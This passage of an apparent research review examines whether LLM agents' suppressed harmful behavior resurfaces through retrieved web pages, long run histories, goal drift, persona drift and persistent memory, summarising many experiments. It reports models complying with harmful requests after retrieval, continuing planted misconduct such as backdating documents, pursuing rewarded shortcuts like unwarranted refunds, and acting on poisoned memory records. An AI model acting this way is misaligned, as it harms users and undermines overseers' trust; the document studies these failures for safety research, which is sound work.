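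A further experiment measured the probability that the reply would open with a token typical of refusals.

| Text in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Same page with the harmful terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

A retrieved page can sharply change the first token of a new assistant turn. Replacing the harmful terms while keeping the page's warnings restored most of the refusal openings, which suggests that the page's subject triggers the change. The measure is flawed because its list of refusal openings includes "I" and "Unfortunately", which could also begin a reply saying that the page lacks the information. The paper also describes the tested cases as 50 per model in which the page had raised harmfulness, but reports only 26 and 28 such cases among the same 100 requests.

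Together, the lower-scoring pages, the new content and the change in opening tokens are good evidence of resurfacing in two Qwen models. Tracing other model families in the same way would show whether they also add harmful knowledge or mostly reuse what they read.

### Attempts to limit the effect

Fetching a page before the model sees the harmful request removes about a quarter of the increase. It also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. In a test of seven models on harmless trivia, average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 85.0% when they fetched the page one turn earlier. But an agent that runs its own searches needs the request before it can choose a page, so this order suits systems in which the user or the software picks the document.

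Screening the pages works poorly because many are harmless by themselves. Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.8% of the opposing pages and 39.4% of the most enabling ones. Given the request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs, but mostly because the requests were openly harmful. With a neutral request to summarize the same pages, it flagged 35.0%.

Filtering the model's replies was more effective. It cut the share of Agent replies scoring 3 or more from 46.4% to 5.1%, but had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. Pan and colleagues instead added a check on whether a request is acceptable before the agent uses any tools, with the tools described in plain text. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%.

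### Newer and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because sending them the questions would break the providers' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues tested six closed models, none of them from 2026. Opposing pages raised harmfulness by 0.07 to 0.09 points on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.22 on DeepSeek-V3 and by 0.39 and 0.61 on two Gemini models.

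These averages leave out copyright requests. For those, the opposing pages made four of the six models much less compliant, probably because a page about copyright enforcement rarely contains the work the user wants. The effect of how the page was delivered also varied by model. Five closed models scored higher when they fetched the page while answering, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 points lower.

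Stronger models may also refuse before they retrieve anything. When Nawal and colleagues gave models harmful requests and let them choose whether to fetch a page, Qwen2.5-3B tried to fetch one for 85.1% of requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. Experiments that supply a page in advance skip this decision, so they overstate how often the problem would arise in an agent that decides for itself whether to search.

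The closest test on frontier models from 2026 involves images. Takehi and colleagues gave models harmful requests about pictures, with and without tools for zooming in, reading text, labeling objects and running code. They measured how often each model failed to refuse.

| Model | Failed to refuse, no tools | Failed to refuse, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
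| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |

The increases are small but consistent, and they persisted with simplified prompts. The change was larger in a system with tools built in by its developer. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of requests in its ordinary form and 48.2% with its own image tools.

The tools' output seems to have mattered little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture produced almost the same failure rate as a real one, about 34%. In AgentREVEAL, the subject of the page was decisive. The two results may be compatible, because the fake tool still returned a picture related to the harmful request. A closer comparison would use a tool that returns an unrelated picture.

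Failures also became more common as models made more tool calls, even on requests that the same model had refused without tools. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results. Alternatively, refusing could be what reduces the number of tool calls, since a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to keep calling tools.

Among requests that models refused both with and without tools, the share of refusals that opened by describing the picture rose from about 19% without tools to 52% with them. The models still refused these requests, but later in the reply. For a model whose safety training mostly affects its first few tokens, starting with a description could make refusal less likely.

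Newer agents may also be less likely to stop when their documents lack an answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested search tools that could withhold results for unanswerable questions. With these tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models declined to answer much more often, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered from memory. The questions were not harmful, so the results are not direct evidence about refusal, but they suggest that missing information would restrain Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 less than it restrained the small models in RAG-Safety-Bench.

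To settle the question for current agents, researchers would need to give them each harmful request once with relevant web pages and once with unrelated ones, keeping the wording and tools the same. They would also need to count safety refusals separately from replies that the page lacks the answer, and check whether any harmful content came from the page.

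## Errors, abandoned goals and length in long runs

After a hundred steps, much of an agent's context is a record of what it has said and done. This record is the closest thing to a forced prefix that an agent reads in ordinary work, because the model wrote it and it carries the assistant tag. It differs from a forced prefix in that a new turn still begins after each message.

Agents often get worse late in a long run, and the record of the run could contribute in several ways. It may contain mistakes, show the agent pursuing a goal it should have dropped, or simply be long. The share of tasks completed doesn't distinguish these causes, so researchers have edited the record and measured how the agent's next steps changed.

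### Mistakes in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" were worth 12 and "chair" −5, the correct answers after those two words would be 12 and 7. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and required them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

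All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

This alone doesn't show that the history did any damage. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

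*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. A model can therefore fail a long task even if its accuracy per step never drops. To test whether accuracy does drop, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the run went on.

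To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Accuracy fell by turn 100 even when every past answer was correct, probably because of the length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so the mistakes themselves must matter too. The researchers call this second effect *self-conditioning*.

Larger models handled long runs better. Given a fully correct history, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this drop comes from the same skill that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt, since a model that is good at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

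Reasoning removed the effect, but only in models trained to reason. Qwen3 models in their thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still lost accuracy as errors accumulated. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have made each turn more independent of the last. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

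Asking models to check their earlier answers helped less. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A simpler remedy is a *sliding window*, in which the software keeps only the most recent turns. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. The remedy suits this task unusually well because the model needs only its latest total from earlier turns.

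On other tasks, cutting the context can make performance worse. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents that kept their full context with agents given compressed or padded context. With the full context, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. With compression, the factor was about 0.50, so the odds fell faster as runs got longer. Padding lowered success at every length but hardly changed the rate of decline. The number of dependent steps therefore mattered more than the amount of text, and compression probably removed information that later steps needed.

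### A wrong value carried forward

A follow-up study, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), shows how a single false entry can persist. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to process a long series of records and write with each answer how many it had processed so far. In 20 runs of 400 steps, this count was never wrong.

Serval then changed one past answer, at about step 100, so that its counter was 10 too high. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the model was still counting from the false value in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before every message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

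This differs from the self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where past mistakes made new ones more likely. After the false entry in Serval's experiment, the model kept adding 1 correctly, so Sinha and colleagues' measure would have scored those turns as correct. The task also required the model to carry the count forward, so trusting the previous entry was reasonable.

Irrelevant text could break the counter even when the history contained no mistakes. Serval inserted a block of unrelated prose and made-up codes before each message, and the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. The block had much less effect, and possibly none, on how the model handled the current record. In a later test of 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block. It failed in none when the block was followed by the correct count, and in 19 when the block was followed by neutral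 text of the same length.

A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. It was used in 15 runs. Of these, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. Repeating important facts seems to help, but in the experiment the facts came from software that already had the right answer. An agent on a real task may have no such source.

Similar patterns may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Nobody edited the histories of those runs, so an agent may have repeated a mistake because the problem was still too hard, not because it had read its earlier attempt.

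These experiments show that finished messages under the assistant tag can influence the next turn, which the argument about resurfacing depends on. But the models continue an ordinary mistake, not a suppressed behavior.

### A goal that the agent should have dropped

*Goal drift* occurs when an agent departs from its assigned goal over a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, is either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. No stock serves both goals, so the agent's purchases show which one it is following, whatever it writes about its intentions.

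Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no competing goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, later used the same fund with a simpler score for each step:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget.

The aligned budget is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, and the misaligned budget is the money in the others. An agent that puts 70% of its money in aligned stocks and 30% in misaligned ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the misaligned share. Uninvested money counts as half misaligned, so an agent that bought nothing would score 0.5 without pursuing either goal.

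One of Arike and colleagues' tests pressured the agent with news articles and emails that favored the other goal but contained no instruction to change goals. Drift was small when the system prompt stated the goal forcefully. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then return to its main goal without a reminder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps spent on the opposite goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back, though it sometimes kept a few it should have sold.

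Drift grew as the temporary phase got longer, which could have been due to the length itself or to the examples in the history. To test length alone, the researchers replaced the whole phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past actions with meaningless sentences, and drift rose with the number of these sentences.

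The second result is harder to interpret than the first. An agent that copies meaningless sentences can't trade, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal. Most of the correlations behind the comparison also weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Taking over another agent's run

By March 2026, pressure alone no longer had much effect. Menon and colleagues tested newer models from four developers over 30 steps, and all stayed close to zero drift; only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

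The researchers then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made further investments that increased the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble following it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently followed the right goal.

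Another takeover used a run in which GPT-4o-mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then for ten more, when it should already have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. The table compares four models across these settings and two further tests.

| Model | Took over a run that had drifted under pressure | Took over after a 32-step temporary goal | Adopted a new goal despite its own history | Followed the system prompt over the user |
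|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept the goal | Recovered fully | Yes | 100% of runs |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept the goal | Not consistently | Yes | 100% of runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Not consistently | No | Third-highest rate |

Some of the drift measured after a takeover comes from stocks the model inherited. Most models that took over after the temporary goal put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the inherited ones, which count in full toward the drift score. Menon and colleagues still call this drift because the system prompt required the agent to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. When they left out that explicit requirement, GPT-5-mini no longer followed the goal perfectly, so part of a drift score can reflect unclear instructions. The first takeover gives better evidence that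 the history changed behavior, because Qwen and Gemini made the drift worse with their own trades.

The third test in the table used each model's own history. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions and continued the run for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

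Menon and colleagues had expected models to stay especially consistent with their own earlier messages. The test can't confirm this, because the same model always ran both phases. It also doesn't rule out a harmless explanation, because the new instruction appeared at the start of the context with no notice of the change. A model might reasonably conclude from 15 steps of accepted work that profit was still the goal.

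In the last test, the system prompt asked for profit and a user message asked for low emissions. The models that obeyed the system prompt did not always resist drift, which suggests that drift is not mainly a failure to rank the system prompt above the user. The two GPT-5 models did both, but Qwen3-235B did fairly well at obeying the system prompt and badly at resisting drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always followed the user, yet it adopted the new goal without difficulty in the reversal test. Training on conflicts between instructions may therefore do little for an agent whose own past actions favor the wrong goal.

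These results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the agent to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while hospital messages and patient deaths pushed it to consider medical need. When newer models took over a run that had drifted under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned goal. The choices were simpler than in the investment fund, which may explain the difference. A drift score is also a poor measure of safety, since an agent that drifted in this emergency room would be treating the sickest patients first.

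Training also does not suppress either investment goal, since these models buy shares in a polluting company or a clean one whenever a user asks. Inherited drift shows that an agent's record can outweigh its instructions, but testing whether suppressed behavior resurfaces requires a record of conduct that the model would normally refuse.

### Harmful actions in the history

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) came closer to such a test with 100 short scenarios. Each describes three harmful actions the agent has already taken, then offers four next steps. Two are safe, such as reporting the problem. Of the two unsafe steps, one continues the misconduct and the other makes it worse. In one scenario, a student has bought a leaked exam and must decide whether to keep using it.

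The study covered 17 models under two system prompts. The only instruction in the neutral prompt was to choose an action. The other prompt added one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history.

| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, consistency required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
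| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

With the neutral prompt, a harmful record had no visible effect on the Claude and GPT-5.5 models. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues placed longer trajectories in models' own turns, newer models usually stopped misbehaving.

Gemini and DeepSeek behaved very differently. Their results under the neutral prompt are the study's best candidates for resurfacing, because nobody asked them to continue the misconduct and safe options were available. However, the order of the options explained part of the result. When Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them, Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 47% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 42%.

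The neutral prompt also lacks a control, because the study varied the number of harmful past actions only when the prompt required consistency. Under that requirement, Gemini chose an unsafe step in 4% of scenarios after three safe past actions and in 100% after a single harmful one. The history had a strong influence, but Gemini had been instructed to follow it. It remains unknown how often Gemini would choose an unsafe step under the neutral prompt with a safe history or with none.

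The jump from 0% to over 90% in the strongest Claude and GPT models reflects both resurfacing and obedience. The record supplied the harmful content, and a sentence added to the system prompt, which has the highest priority, instructed the model to act on it. That sentence contained no harmful request, and with a safe history every model stayed at 8% or below. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that pressure to be consistent overpowers refusal training, and that more capable models are more affected because they are better at following examples. But these models may just be better at following system prompts, which would explain equally well why Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini mostly resisted.

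An experiment could distinguish these explanations by describing the misconduct in the system prompt and ordering the model to continue it, without providing any history. If the stronger models refused that order but complied when the same conduct appeared as their own past actions, the history would be affecting their behavior beyond clarifying the instruction.

Several models also chose a kind of misconduct that was not in the history. In a scenario about a student who had discarded inconvenient survey data, 13 of the 17 models chose an unsafe step when the prompt required consistency. Nine of them, including Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned, although the history contained no forged document. The models only had to select this step from a list.

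The scenarios are very different from a working agent's runs. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the past actions himself as short descriptions, and the software sent them in a user message rather than as the model's own turns. Each model made one choice per scenario, with reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it. In Sinha and colleagues' task, models continued earlier mistakes unless they reasoned first, so these figures may be too high for agents that think before they act. Placing the record in the model's own turns could raise the rates.

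### Length without a bad example

A long context can affect refusals even when it contains nothing to imitate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks and simulated tools for carrying them out. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens, usually random tokens placed after the task. They used a language model to judge whether the agent refused and a fixed scoring guide to measure how much of the task it completed.

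GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract says Grok 4 Fast's rate fell to about 10%, but the results section says it halved, which would be about 40%.

Neither change in refusals is good evidence about safety. As GPT-4.1-nano refused more, its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused the extra refusals. A confused agent may decline because it can't find the task, much as the models in RAG-Safety-Bench declined when random documents lacked the answer. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmful tasks also collapsed, so it didn't complete more of them despite refusing less.

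The other two models changed less. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed slightly more of the harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused a little less often. Its refusals then jumped as the context neared the model's limit. The small rise in completions is the only sign in the study that length alone might make a model carry out more harmful tasks.

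The distance between the request and the reply could explain some of the damage. The performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast fell faster when padding came after the task than when it came before. Takehi and colleagues likewise found that repeating the request after the last tool result made models refuse more often. In the middle of a long run, the text an agent has accumulated usually sits after the request, which is the worse position for padding.

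Padding the context with fiction or encyclopedia articles reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than padding it with random tokens, and a list of other tasks reduced it most. Random tokens help isolate the effect of length, but no agent accumulates 200,000 of them in ordinary work, so the figures probably overstate what length alone would do.

A refusal can also come too late to prevent all of the harm, as when an agent searches for a victim's address and then declines to write the threatening letter. In a small share of cases, the agent called at least one tool before it refused. These late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals when the padding was long, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

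*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a newer benchmark of long agent runs, reports the reverse order, with some agents refusing an unsafe task at first and completing it later in the same run. This was uncommon in the strongest models and much more frequent in weaker ones. A suppressed behavior clearly returned in those runs, but length may not have been the reason. The benchmark also includes gradual persuasion by the user and attacks through the agent's environment, and an agent that gives in to persuasion is responding to the content of the new messages rather than the number of earlier ones.

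### Leaving the assistant persona

Long conversations can change a model's refusals, but they can also cause *persona drift*, a gradual move away from the helpful character that developers train a model to adopt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this inside a model. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. The axis is the difference between two averages,

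*v* = (mean activations as the ordinary assistant) − (mean activations across the other characters).

Projecting a reply's activations onto *v* shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions about the nature of AI.

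Length does not seem to be the main cause, because coding conversations did not drift. Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. The earlier conversation matters indirectly, because it shapes what the user writes next.

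Drift made harmful answers more likely, though far from certain. In a separate test, the researchers told a model to play a character for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The farther the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Because the model was told to play a character, this test doesn't show how often natural drift leads to harm.

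An intervention gives better evidence that the persona plays a causal role. Lu and colleagues changed the activations *h* only when the projection fell below a minimum τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

If the projection is already above τ, the last term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula raises the projection to τ. On prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

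In one of their case studies, resurfacing seems to happen without a deliberate attack. A simulated user in emotional distress talked with Llama 3.3 70B, which gradually left its assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations above the minimum reduced this. However, this is a single conversation with an older model, and agents mostly do bounded technical work, which kept all three models close to their usual persona.

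### What would show resurfacing

Past mistakes and abandoned goals resemble a forced prefix more than length does. With mistakes and abandoned goals, the model continues a pattern in text it treats as its own, and changing the pattern changes the result even when the amount of text stays about the same. Long padding contains no pattern to continue, and its effects on refusal vary between models.

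The resemblance is only partial, because models can break the pattern at the start of a new turn. Qwen3's thinking models ignored a history full of wrong answers, and GPT-5.1 recovered from every run it took over in the investment fund. But reasoning doesn't fully protect a model. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still had trouble following the right goal after some takeovers.

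To show resurfacing, an experiment would have to start with a request that the agent reliably refuses in a fresh session. It would then repeat the request after records of sound work, ordinary mistakes or harmful actions, all of equal length and all in the model's own turns. If only the harmful record led to more harm, that would mean the agent was continuing a suppressed behavior. If ordinary mistakes had the same effect, the agent would more likely have become careless in general. If even sound work had that effect, length would be the simplest explanation. The system prompt could not demand consistency, and the agent would have to carry out the next step itself instead of choosing it from a list.

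## Notes and memory carried between sessions

An agent's record of a run usually drops out of the context when the session ends. Persistent memory keeps part of it, often as a few sentences that a model wrote about what happened. Those sentences can influence later sessions in which the original text is no longer available.

### From one session to the next

Memory works in three stages: writing, storage and retrieval. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express them in two equations. During a session, the software adds new records to the memory:

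*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*),

where *M* is the existing memory, *U* is everything the user supplies in that session, including documents, and *W* is the mechanism that decides what to save. In a later session with input *U′*, the reply is

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*)),

where *R* selects records and *G* is the language model. The documents from the earlier session appear only in the first equation, so the later reply depends on them only through what the software saved.

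In some assistants, the model saves records by calling a memory tool, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. Some systems store whole passages, while others extract short facts, link notes or merge new records into old ones. When a new session starts, the software may put every record into the context, pick those most similar to the user's request, or use another model to select them.

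A record can lose its origin at any of these stages. Suppose the page that the library agent noted as out of date lists the Eastside branch as no longer open on Sundays. The software then saves "Eastside is closed on Sundays", without the source or the agent's doubt. A month later, the user asks where to study on Sunday, and the software places that sentence before the request.

The tag can change too. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues' *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, puts retrieved records before the user's request. The tag can also change in *compaction*, when a summary replaces a long context mid-task. *RECAP* (2026) returns the summary in a new user message, and one version of *FOCUS* (2026) returns it as the agent's own turn. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) labels the summary it gives the agent as "written by you before a context reset".

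Text that began at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy can come back in saved notes under the user's tag or the model's own. If the notes are also in the model's style, role confusion makes the model even less likely to treat the text as foreign. The instructions in *FOCUS* tell the model that its future self will trust the notes "as its own record", and ask it to state where each fact came from.

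### Experience from ordinary work

Memory can affect refusals even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 50 ordinary programming problems to a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on them over three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

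Refusals fell from 159 requests (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and successful attacks rose from 1 (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). The other 40 replies with memory were neither refusals nor successes; the judge's scale has intermediate scores for irrelevant or incomplete code. This looks like resurfacing, because the weights and the requests stayed the same and the strategies came from harmless work.

The experiment doesn't show that the strategies themselves caused the change. Without memory, the model's instructions were a single sentence describing it as a helpful coding assistant. The memory condition added an instruction to learn from earlier successful tasks, followed by the strategies. Shao and colleagues report no run with unrelated text of equal length, so the new instruction or the extra length could explain some of the drop. Small differences in setup seem to matter. Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of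 the same requests at the start of one memory experiment, but only 36.3% at the start of a different experiment in the same paper. After the memory experiment, it refused 11.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, did control for prompt length. Their agents saved lessons from harmless web or household tasks and retrieved three at a time when given harmful ones. All seven models carried out more harmful tasks with these lessons. For five of the models, the researchers also tested replacing the lessons with an equal length of extra system instructions. The table gives the results for harmful web tasks.

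| Model | Carried out, no experience | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the increase. However, the control added text that elaborated on the system instructions instead of replacing the lessons, so it doesn't show whether the content has to be relevant. Putting unrelated text where the lessons were, or using lessons about an unrelated kind of task, would test this.

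These figures also measure how many harmful tasks an agent completes, which can rise because the agent has become more competent. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. In some, the lessons had only corrected the format of the agent's output, so it could finish a task it had tried and failed before. This was the main cause in 0% to 17% of the web cases, depending on the model, and in 18% to 39% of the household cases. These cases are not resurfacing, because the agent had not refused the task earlier.

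In most of the other cases, the lessons supplied steps that were harmless in their original setting, or a general routine for getting a task done. GPT-4o also behaved less safely as it retrieved more lessons. Both findings fit ordinary continuation, since every lesson shows an agent carrying out a task rather than declining one. When agents had also been given harmful tasks and saved their refusals, safety declined less, but they refused more harmless requests.

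### Shortcuts that past feedback rewarded

Agents also copy actions that earned high ratings in the past, even when those actions don't suit the new request. Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with six handwritten memories, three of successful interactions and three of failures. In one case, the memories showed that refunds led to satisfied customers, and the agent issued a refund to someone who had only asked about the exchange policy. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. An automated judge counted 39 unsafe replies out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one run, and 14 for GPT-5.

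Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated this test on eleven newer models. They did not repeat the refusal experiment, so the evidence for the fall from 99.4% to 54.4% still comes from the original study. The table shows the rates of unsafe replies for seven of the models, averaged over the four fields.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
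|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20% | 80% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Shao and colleagues found no unsafe replies without memory. In the newer test, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies in 40% to 80% of the sales cases without memory, so the judge may have marked sales replies unsafe for reasons unrelated to memory. The increases in customer service and medicine are easier to attribute to memory, because nearly all the models gave no unsafe replies in those cases without it.

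Most of this is not suppressed behavior resurfacing. In the customer-service cases, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and gave each action's success rate as a guide. An agent that gives refunds under those conditions is pursuing the goal it was given, and training doesn't suppress refunds. The medical cases are closer to resurfacing, since training presumably does discourage telling a badly injured person to relax. Models were generally safest in finance, where one case involved stealing from a grandparent.

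Agents can also develop shortcuts without hand-written memories. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B collect its own memories across 100 simulated customer conversations. It behaved well until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its rate of unsafe replies had jumped. The researchers describe one such run, so the timing may be accidental.

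Experience can also improve safety. Liu and colleagues tested a file of behavioral instructions that one agent had rewritten after spending time on a forum for AI agents, where many posts were about security. The file lowered the success rate of prompt injection on all four models.

### Planted records

In a *memory poisoning* attack, someone puts text where an agent will read it, so that the agent's software saves a false or malicious record. The attacker doesn't need to have access to the memory itself or be present when the record takes effect.

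Pulipaka and colleagues paired 700 documents with records that an attacker might want saved, such as an invented preference for a brand. Of the pairs, 500 concerned the assistant's conversation and 200 concerned its actions. They tested six models, then put planted records into new sessions to see whether the models used them. The last column of the table counts only sessions where the task was related to the record and the record was in the context.

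| Model | Saved a record about conversation | Saved a record about actions | Acted on a record about actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

In these runs, the models saved the records themselves. When a separate program saved them, the rates were lower for every model, including GPT-5.5, whose rates were 75.0% and 46.5%. A second model that selected memories for the new session retrieved planted records for at least 90% of related requests but at most 18% of unrelated ones. With all the stages combined, the attacks on actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

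Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much the loss of origin matters. The model rarely saved a planted record about actions while the suspicious document was in its context. But when such a record was already in memory, it looked like something the user had said, and the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks.

A model that follows a planted preference is acting on a false belief about its user. Some of the planted records were meant to cause behavior that training discourages, such as leaking data, but the study didn't measure whether the models would have refused direct requests from the user to do the same things. The study therefore provides strong evidence of misplaced trust but only weak evidence that discouraged behavior resurfaces.

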